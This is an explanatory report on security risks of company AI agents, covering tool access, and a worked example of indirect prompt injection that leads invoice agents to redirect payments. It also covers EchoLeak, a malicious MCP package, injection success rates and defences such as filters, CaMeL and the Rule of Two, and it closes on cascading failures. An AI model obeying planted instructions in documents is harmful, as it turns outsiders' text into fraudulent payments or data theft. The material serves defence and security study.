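# Security Risks of AI Agents in Companies: Tool Access, Cascading Failures and Agents That Outnumber Staff

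## What an AI agent is and how it acts on company systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools and observes the result. A language model is a program that reads and produces text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The tools connect the model to other software, such as a mailbox, customer database, code repository or payment system. Companies in finance, healthcare, technology and many other industries now use agents to answer customers, process documents, write code and manage their computer systems.

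The security risks come from connecting the model to tools. A language model can misread a document or follow an instruction that an outsider has hidden in it. An employee may catch the mistake if the model only drafts a reply, but a model with tools can turn it into a sent email, a changed record or a payment. Some companies have also begun to link agents so that one works on another's output, and an early fault can then pass through several agents before a person sees it.

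### The loop and the parts around the model

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by its loop of planning, acting and observing. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for Australia's industry department.

A turn of the loop might begin when an employee asks whether a delivery has arrived. The model receives the question with a list of available tools and their descriptions. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in the details, such as a request to look up order 7731. The model can only write the request. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, reads it, runs the lookup in the warehouse database and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes either another tool call or a reply to the employee.

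Because the harness is ordinary code, a company can build limits into it that apply regardless of what text the model produces. The harness can block a request or hold a payment until a person approves it. It can also stop the loop after a maximum number of turns. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this precaution as common.

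Everything the model considers at a given step must fit in its context window, the text it can read at once. The window can hold the company's standing instructions, the employee's question, an email the agent has just opened and the results of earlier tool calls. Mixing these together makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Reid and colleagues note that agents can lose important context or drift from the task in long interactions. Memory is storage outside the window. The harness saves notes there from one job and loads them into a later one, so a wrong note can outlast the job that produced it.

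Many agents start work with no user waiting. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026 that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, uses "trigger" for a condition that causes an agent to act. The arrival of an email can be a trigger.

A connector sits between the harness and each application and translates tool calls into commands the application accepts. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024. It gives agents one consistent way to query databases, trigger workflows and fetch live data, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026). By July 2026 Anthropic, which created the protocol, listed more than 950 MCP servers (programs that open an application to agents through MCP) in its directory, according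 to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### Chatbots, workflows, agents and systems of agents

Sellers use the word "agent" loosely, and the differences matter for security because they determine who or what chooses the next action.

With a plain chatbot, a person makes any changes to company systems. For example, an accounts clerk might paste in an invoice, ask what it is for, and then make any resulting change in the accounts system themselves.

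In a fixed workflow, a programmer chooses the actions in advance. For example, code might take each invoice from a mailbox, send it to a model to extract the amount and order number, and pass the answer to a comparison routine, always in that order. The model may get the amount wrong, but it cannot decide to email the supplier. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools.

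A single agent asked to find out why an invoice doesn't match an order might search the mailbox for a late change to the order, open the contract and then write to the buyer. No one specified those steps in advance, and the agent would take different steps for a different invoice.

A system of several agents exists as soon as one agent can affect what another does or knows. Reid and colleagues deliberately keep this definition broad, so it includes agents that send each other direct messages and agents that only share a file that one writes and another reads. The agents can all have the same design, since a company can run many instances of one agent, each with its own context. An agent may also start others, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task.

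Real products can fall between these categories. A chat window may have an agent behind it, and much of what companies called agents in 2025 was closer to a workflow. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 systems in live or pilot use and found that 16 followed a structured workflow. One of the 16 prepared requests for insurance approval. It always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed the medical need and identified risks, in that order, and the model could make choices only within each stage. An agentic workflow is a business process in which one or more agents carry out linked steps like these.

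### Accounts, credentials and permissions

An agent can reach a company's order database only through an account, which records who a user is and what that user may do. The agent proves it may use the account with a credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Authentication checks the credential to establish who is asking. Authorisation then checks whether the account may take the requested action, so an agent that has proved its identity can still be refused.

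After a program logs in, the login system issues it an access token, a string of characters that the program usually attaches to later requests instead of logging in again for each one. A token usually has an expiry date and covers a stated set of actions. Many tokens work for anyone who presents them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires or someone cancels it.

Service accounts belong to programs instead of people, and companies used them for jobs such as nightly backups long before they had agents. An agent can run under its own service account or with the permissions of the employee using it. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had its agent mirror each user's permissions. Another gave its agent read-only access, so it could write bug reports for engineers but not alter the live system. In Anthropic's products, an administrator can approve a connector once for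 the whole company, and employees then get access through their existing groups in the company's identity system. These choices determine what an agent can reach and whose name appears in the records of its actions.

To make a payment, the model writes a tool call for a transfer, and the harness attaches the token, so the model never needs access to it. The bank's system confirms that the token is genuine, checks that the account is allowed to schedule a transfer of that size, and schedules it. Neither check covers the model's reason for the request, so a transfer based on a misread invoice can pass both.

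### An invoice workflow with four agents

A hypothetical manufacturer buys parts from several hundred suppliers and has four agents in its accounts department, each with its own service account.

| Agent | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox agent | Messages and attachments in the shared invoice mailbox | Creates invoice records; forwards requests to update supplier details |
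| Matching agent | Invoice records, purchase orders, delivery notes | Marks an invoice as matched or disputed |
| Supplier-records agent | Supplier file, invoice records, forwarded requests | Supplier's address, contact and bank account number |
| Payments agent | Matched invoices, supplier file | Schedules transfers in the bank's system, up to a set limit |

A supplier emails an invoice for €12,400 against order 7731. The email triggers the mailbox agent, which extracts the supplier, invoice number, order number, amount and bank details and writes each into its own field. Reid and colleagues call this a structured handoff and recommend it over free text, where missing information is easy to overlook, because the next agent or a simple program can detect an empty field. The matching agent then finds the order and the delivery note, compares quantities and prices, and marks the invoice as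 matched. If the documents had disagreed, it would have marked the invoice as disputed and a clerk would have taken over.

The supplier-records agent acts only when an invoice or message gives details that differ from the supplier file, such as a new bank account. For each matched invoice, the payments agent takes the account number from the supplier file and schedules the transfer for the due date. A finance manager can cancel a transfer until the bank sends the money.

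The division follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving an identity only the access its current task needs. It is much more careful than the arrangement in a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, where one procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and the company reviews its permissions only at launch. But the four sets of permissions are still connected. The supplier-records agent enters account numbers in the supplier file based on messages that anyone outside the company can send. The payments agent never opens an email, but it pays whatever account number the file contains.

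### What companies had deployed by mid-2026

Few companies seem to have had anything like these four agents by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, and found two dominant patterns.

The most common agents inside companies were productivity agents: coding assistants, research agents, and assistants that handle scheduling and bookings. Companies favoured them where a person could review the output or, in the case of code, a program could test it. Office software suppliers were also building agents into their everyday products, so non-technical staff had access to agents by default.

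Companies gave agents that dealt with people outside the company little freedom. Some turned submitted documents into structured data, much as the mailbox agent does. Others answered customers' questions from a handbook and refused when they found no relevant source. Some of these systems had several stages, with a router that sent each query to a specialist agent. But the router typically handed over only once, passing on all the original context, and often only one agent was active at a time.

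Companies rarely connected agents deliberately, except in coding products that start sub-agents. Agents working for different employees sometimes interacted by accident in a shared document, calendar or codebase. The consultations turned up no company that linked agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. These findings come from a small group (the report thanks ten people for their help), and the authors present them as a description of an early market, not a forecast. They also note that a company can end up with a multi-agent system without building one, because a customer using its service may be using an agent too.

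Older evidence from a larger sample also suggests caution about autonomy. Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in live or pilot use. About 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems and outside customers of 40%, while the other 8% mainly served other software. Despite the limits on autonomy, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential information. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, so the percentages describe keen early builders better than companies in general.

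Surveys of big companies suggest faster adoption in 2026. In April and May, KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion for *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). It found that 18% were orchestrating several agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier. In September KPMG put the share "developing or deploying" multi-agent systems at 25%, up from 6% in each of the two previous quarters.

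These figures do not form one series, because the 6% and the 18% both cover the second quarter and so must measure different categories. KPMG elsewhere describes the 25% as companies that "have deployed" such systems. KPMG also sells advice on AI. The rise is probably real, but some of it is projects that companies are still building, and an executive whose programmers use a coding product with sub-agents could fairly answer yes. The figures do not show that chains like the invoice workflow have become common.

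McKinsey, another consultancy that sells AI services, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June and found that growth in agent use was concentrated in large firms (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year before. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Across the whole sample, no more than 12% reported scaling agents in any single function. The most common functions were IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

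The latest figures, however, suggest that companies are becoming less willing to let agents act unsupervised. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August survey by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56% said they already let some changes reach live systems after automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop in one month may be due as much to who answered as to any change of policy, and the 56% includes companies that only plan to remove the human check as well as those that already have.

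## How access to tools turns text into actions

Anyone with the address of the manufacturer's invoice mailbox can send text to one of its agents. Most of that text is harmless, but a model treats a small part of it as instructions. This is dangerous because the model can turn an instruction into a tool call, which the harness will run.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In September 2022, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, named such planted instructions "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it.

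A direct injection comes from the person using the model, such as a customer who tries to persuade a support agent to ignore its refund rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text in an email, web page or shared file that the agent will read while working for somebody else. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages. When an employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and forwards the messages as if the employee had requested it. Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

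Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. A language model, however, receives everything in its context window as one sequence and predicts what should come next from all of it. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give the company's instructions more weight than an email it reads. This usually works, but it relies on a learned tendency that no code enforces. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same comparison in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, and warned that developers may never be able to eliminate the vulnerability completely.

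Business documents make the problem harder because legitimate ones are full of instructions. An invoice may include instructions to pay within 30 days, quote a reference and use the account printed at the bottom. An agent that ignored all these instructions would be useless in an accounts department. The agent has to judge which instructions its employer would want it to follow, which often depends on facts outside the document, such as whether the supplier has really changed banks.

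### From an email to a payment

Suppose someone posing as a supplier sends an invoice to the shared mailbox. The invoice gives a new bank account and contains a passage, meant for the agent rather than a human reader, that presents the change as already confirmed.

The email triggers the mailbox agent. Its model accepts the planted passage and writes a tool call that forwards a request to update the supplier's details, with a note that someone has verified them. The harness checks that the mailbox agent is allowed to forward such requests and lets the call through.

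The supplier-records agent now has a request from inside the company, with a reassuring note attached. It changes the account number, which its permissions allow. When the supplier's next genuine invoice falls due, the payments agent reads the number from the supplier file and schedules a transfer within its limit. The bank checks the token and the amount, and both pass.

Every permission check in this chain worked as designed, but none covered where the account number came from. The company could have added such a check in ordinary code. The planted note would have had no effect if changes could be marked as verified only by a separate program, after a clerk had phoned the supplier on a number already on file. A waiting period on payments to newly changed accounts would have given the finance manager time to notice.

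The attacker might have succeeded with a plain lie, without any injection. Criminals were sending accounts clerks false bank details long before agents existed, and an agent instructed to accept new details from suppliers will accept false ones too. With injection, an attacker can also get around rules the company did set, such as requiring someone to verify each change. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch a plain lie, because the lie contains none.

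### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, an American computer scientist, described this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

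A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, because that person has induced it to do so. The supplier-records agent fits the definition. It may edit the supplier file, the person who sent the email may not, and the email led it to make the edit on that person's behalf. (Whose authority an agent has misused is harder to say when it runs with an employee's permissions.)

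Three other failures can look the same on a bank statement:

| Failure | In the invoice workflow | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A thief copies the payments agent's token and sends transfers to the bank directly | Cancel the token and issue a new one |
| Excessive permissions | The mailbox agent can also edit the supplier file, though its job never requires it | Remove the access |
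| Honest mistake | The mailbox agent reads €12,400 as €124,000 | Compare the amount with the order |

A thief can steal an agent's token without involving the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that thieves can steal agents' keys when a company keeps them unchanged for long periods, shares them among several agents or protects them badly. Replacing a stolen token stops the thief from using it, but doesn't fix a confused deputy, an agent tricked into misusing its own access, because the agent will use the new token when the next malicious email arrives.

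An agent may have excessive permissions for years without causing harm. The agencies' examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Extra access increases the damage a confused deputy can do, but removing it does not always prevent the failure. The supplier-records agent has exactly the access its job needs and still sends the money to the wrong place. In an honest mistake, no outsider is directing the agent, so investigators will not find an attacker.

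Some ways of confusing a deputy are simpler than prompt injection. In another scenario from the agencies, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it broad power to write and delete files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs. The employee didn't need to hide anything, because the system checked the agent's permissions but not whether the employee was allowed to make the request.

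### A compromised tool in a procurement workflow

The agencies use the term "confused deputy" for their scenario of the procurement agent with overly broad access. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The attacker then sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The attack triggers no alerts, and the audit logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection.

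Those requests meet every part of the definition. But the agencies also write that the attacker "inherits" the agent's privileges, which could also describe stolen credentials. If the compromised tool had exposed the agent's token, the attacker could have approved the payments directly. The agent's excessive permissions are a third problem, which existed before the attack. A real incident could easily combine all three.

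Investigators can often tell a confused agent from a thief using the agent's token by comparing records. When a confused agent approves a payment, the harness has a record of the model's tool call, and the finance system has a matching entry. When a thief uses the token from elsewhere, the finance system has an entry with no matching tool call. A company that keeps only the finance system's log sees the agent's name in both cases. Even the harness's record of a confused agent will look normal unless it includes the text the model read before making the call.

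### Risks from the tools themselves

The procurement attack began with a tool, and tools are themselves a source of untrusted text. Before using a tool, a model reads a description of what it does, usually written by the tool's supplier, and afterwards it reads the tool's reply. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, concludes that descriptions can change which tool a model chooses before any tool has returned a result. The Australian agency and its partners similarly say that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They advise companies to write all descriptions in one standard format without persuasive language.

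Attackers exploit the same weakness with lookalike tools. They publish a tool or an agent under the name of a legitimate one, or a similar name, and wait for developers or agents to pick it. The agencies call this squatting. In September 2025 the software security vendor Koi Security reported a case involving postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark had not made the package. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, and the next one secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The remedy was to remove the package and replace any credentials that had passed through it.

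A review at installation would have passed the first fifteen versions of that package. This is why the agencies recommend that companies approve particular versions of a tool and check them again regularly. They also warn against leaving old permissions unchecked. In their scenario, a customer-support agent uses an outside scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and, because the system still relies on the original decision to allow access, reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check on each request would have limited the damage.

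A tool that works as intended can still deliver an attack. A web search tool returns whatever the page contains, and a customer database returns whatever a customer typed into the "comments" box. According to Jing and colleagues, the basic failure in tool use is that the agent treats content returned by a tool as a trusted instruction. They add that each call in a harmful sequence can look harmless alone. For example, a procurement agent normally reads contracts and emails suppliers, but it leaks a contract if it emails it to the wrong supplier.

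### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison explained that such a sequence can be used to steal data if the agent has access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can control, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction to find the private data and send it away. If the company removes any one of the three conditions, the theft fails, however readily the model follows planted instructions. Willison advised users to avoid the combination altogether because vendors' filters would not catch every attack.

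EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could let an outsider obtain a company's internal information by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents and follow instructions in the email. Its answer could then make the employee's software automatically contact an outside server and send it internal information. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sold AI security, reported the flaw to Microsoft and made it public in June 2025.

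The attack worked without the employee opening the email or clicking on anything. Copilot had no tool for sending data to strangers, but data could leave through the way the application displayed answers, which is easy to miss in a list of an agent's permissions. The researchers also got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers so that customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customers harmed by attackers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product was open to this attack, but it is not evidence that criminals used it.

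Willison's argument is about data theft and only partly covers the invoice workflow, where a fraudster needs only to change an account number, not to read anything private. The three parts can also be split across agents. The mailbox agent reads strangers' text, the supplier-records agent holds the bank details and the payments agent can send money out, so a company that checked each agent separately might approve all of them.

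### How often injections succeed

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, and the lowest attack success rates from late 2026 are close to zero. These rates depend heavily on the type of attack, the number of attempts and the surrounding safeguards.

According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, the GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which means failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a company whose agents read outside email.

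Anthropic published more detail for Claude Fable 5.1. One of its tests is a benchmark that the company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Gray Swan runs public contests in attacking AI models, and the benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models in those contests. In other tests, an automated attacker refined its methods on the same scenarios used for scoring. "Probes" in the table are filters that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a second filter that can block dangerous tool calls.

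| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Success without probes | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 (probes) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 (probes) |
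| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 (probes) |
| Using a web browser | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110 (auto mode) |

In the coding tests, the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% after 15 attempts, on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, to more than half of all attempts by a stronger attacker. That attacker had trained on the test scenarios, which a criminal usually couldn't do, and Anthropic regards the result as a stress test. Repeated attempts against a real company would also raise the chance that someone noticed. Still, the gap shows that a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of how well an agent will resist new ones.

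The coding figures are also high because Anthropic's misuse filters send requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successful attacks were against that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably much more resistant than the 56.87% figure suggests. But customers use the whole product, and the filters meant to prevent misuse made that product more vulnerable to attack.

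The browser result has a different weakness. Anthropic's testers wrote those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models, so the attacker could not adapt. And even if the 1,100 attempts had been independent and typical of what a company will face, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

Scores can also change when the test changes. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the later Fable 5.1 card, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. By then, Gray Swan's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and included answers from the fallback model for the first time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection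 test in the card. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the models Anthropic compared it with, so a model that resists planted text may still comply with a malicious employee.

Outside tests with office tasks gave higher figures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* planted attacks in tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0%. The average over the 21 models in the original comparison was 34.9%, and the rate for Grok 4.5 was 91.4%. The margins of error for the leading models are two to four percentage points, so the order of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance.

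PromptArmor sells AI security and benefits if models look vulnerable, while Anthropic benefits if its own models look safe. In Gray Swan's benchmark, every Claude model tested did better than all rivals. The best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts. In PromptArmor's test, two newer Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude. The two tests used different models and attacks, so both rankings may be right. The choice of model matters, since failure rates in PromptArmor's test differed by a factor of almost 40, but every model failed at least some of the time.

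### What a low rate adds up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 1% after 10 attempts, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

A model that resists an attack once will often resist it again, so real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. According to the formula, the chance of a breach should have passed 78% by the eighth attempt and come close to 100% by the twentieth. Instead, it was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some scenarios were easy to breach, while others withstood all 200 attempts. The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger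 from repeated attacks on one agent, but a 57.1% chance of a breach with safeguards is still high.

The calculation is simpler when an attacker sends one email to many agents. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand emails produce one success on average, whether or not the results are independent. If all the agents use the same model with the same settings, many emails may fail on every agent before one works on a large share of them at once. Only hostile messages count as attempts, not all of the 5,000 invoices a company might handle in a month.

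### Training and filters

Developers respond to these attacks partly by training models to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trains by self-play and uses to find weaknesses, which it then fixes before release. OpenAI built the attacker partly because its newest models had already reached the top of the common robustness tests, so those tests could no longer show where the models were weak.

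Filters work outside the model. Anthropic's probes check incoming text, and the second filter in auto mode checks outgoing tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Filters appeal to companies because they can keep a general-purpose agent without changing what it can do. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios the attacker eventually breached fell only from 38 to 36.

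Neither training nor filters can guarantee protection against an attack that nobody has tried yet. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). When the attacker could adapt to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had usually reported failure rates near zero. The Australian guidance describes input controls as a partial mitigation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that injection may never be fully solved.

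Filters also make agents less useful, because they stop some legitimate work. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the manufacturer's 5,000 monthly invoices, a clerk would have 50 extra messages to check. That trade-off might suit an accounts department, but it would work poorly for an agent that has to answer customers within seconds.

### Keeping untrusted text away from authority

Other researchers assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text, and design the system so that this does little harm. Jing and colleagues see a broad move in this direction, from telling the model how to behave to enforcing limits in the surrounding software.

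*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six such designs. In all of them, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the strictest pattern, the model only picks an action from a fixed menu and never receives the result. In another, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it opens any outside document. A planted instruction then cannot add a payment, but it may still change the contents of an email already on the list. A third pattern gives each document to a separate model instance that can return only a narrow answer, such as a number or "yes", so one malicious invoice cannot affect how the system reads the others.

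Such a system loses the flexibility that makes agents attractive. For example, an agent with a fixed plan can't change course when a contract mentions an unexpected amendment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications to show where each pattern fits, but did not measure how much each one reduces the useful work an agent can do. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for specific tasks.

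*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that protects AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from untrusted documents but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, the software checks those records against the company's rules.

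In the invoice workflow, the second model could still misread the email or be misled by the planted passage, but it could only return an account number, and the software would record that the number came from an outside email. A rule could then block any such number from the supplier file until a clerk confirmed it. Because code enforces this rule, it holds even if the attacker completely controls the second model's output.

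Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. It completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, against 84% for a system with no defence. It also used close to three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. That seems acceptable for payments or customer records. But someone has to write and maintain the rules, and employees who have to confirm actions too often will start clicking "approve" without reading. CaMeL also does not prevent false content. If an email misstates the terms of a contract, the summary will misstate them too. The record of where a value came from can also be lost when the value leaves CaMeL. Once the account number is in an ordinary supplier file, the payments agent cannot tell where it came from.

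Meta proposes a simpler test in *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate outside. An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised, and Meta suggests approval by a person or another reliable check. The third condition is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as outgoing messages. The supplier-records agent meets all three conditions, since it acts on strangers' requests, reads bank details and edits them.

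The rule needs no special software, and a manager can apply it to a list of agents in an afternoon. Meta published it as a design guide without benchmark results, so it is unknown how much useful work the rule prevents. It also guarantees less than CaMeL. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can change records can corrupt those records without access to private data. The rule also leaves unclear whether text that has passed through another agent counts as untrusted. The payments agent reads only the company's own files, so under a literal reading of the rule it could pay the fraudster without supervision.

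## How one mistake spreads through a chain of steps

The invoice workflow can also send money to the wrong account without an attack. Suppose the manufacturer buys from two firms with similar names, Harmon Tools and Harmon Toolworks. An invoice arrives from Harmon Toolworks, but the mailbox agent records the supplier as Harmon Tools. The supplier-records agent finds that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file for Harmon Tools, so it updates the file. The matching agent then finds that the order went to Harmon Toolworks and marks the invoice as disputed. A clerk corrects the supplier's name on the invoice, and it goes through. The file for Harmon Tools still lists Harmon Toolworks' bank account, so the next payment meant for Harmon Tools goes to Harmon Toolworks.

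The clerk has fixed the invoice record but doesn't know about the changed account. The payments agent sends the money for three unpaid Harmon Tools invoices to Harmon Toolworks. Only the mailbox agent misread anything. The supplier-records agent and the payments agent worked as designed, but with wrong information.

### What counts as a cascading failure

In a cascading failure, one fault spreads to later steps or other agents, which accept it and produce further faults. Cascading failures are the eighth entry in a list for AI agents by OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list in December 2025. According to OWASP, more than 100 people from industry and research helped to write it.

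| Entry | Risk | Incident named at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack: planted text redirects an agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse: an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse, for example with leaked credentials | None |
| ASI04 | Supply chain vulnerabilities in tools and other components | An attack through GitHub's MCP server |
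| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT, an early agent |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | None |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents: concealment or self-directed action | Replit, a coding platform |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the entries are "not theoretical risks", but the launch post gives no example of a cascading failure. Most of the evidence for cascading failures comes from experiments.

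OWASP's broad definition, quoted by Fainstein in *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, covers a single fault that "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm". The fault may be a hallucination (a false statement that a model makes up), a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. Reid and colleagues use a narrower term, "cascading reliability failures", for cases where one agent produces an erroneous output and another accepts it as valid. This needs no attacker, and the harm doesn't have to reach the whole system. The Harmon payments clearly meet the narrower definition, but it is debatable whether three misdirected payments amount to "system-wide harm".

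Ordinary software can also fail in cascades, but it often contains a fault by crashing. Adversa AI, which sells AI security, argues that the boundaries between agents are weaker because they communicate in natural language, so one agent's malformed output can become the next agent's input. For example, a database would reject "soon" as a payment date, but a language model will usually try to interpret it.

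Several other failures can look like cascades. A single agent may get the last calculation in a long task wrong, but no later step relies on that error. Forty instances of the mailbox agent may all read 03/04 as 3 April when the supplier meant 4 March. They fail together because they share a model and instructions, and none of them misled another. Reid and colleagues also describe "shared-understanding drift", in which agents keep adapting to each other until their common terms no longer fit the facts. For instance, "matched" might slowly come to mean "close enough", and there would be no initial error to find.

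Investigators can ask whether correcting the first fault early would have prevented the later ones. It would have in the Harmon case, but correcting one of the forty date errors would have left the other 39 in place.

### How errors add up over many steps

A chain of *n* independent steps, each with probability *p* of success, succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ if nobody repairs an error. For example, if each step works 95% of the time, a chain of 20 such steps succeeds only about 36% of the time.

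| Success rate of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To get a 20-step job right nine times out of ten, a company needs each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

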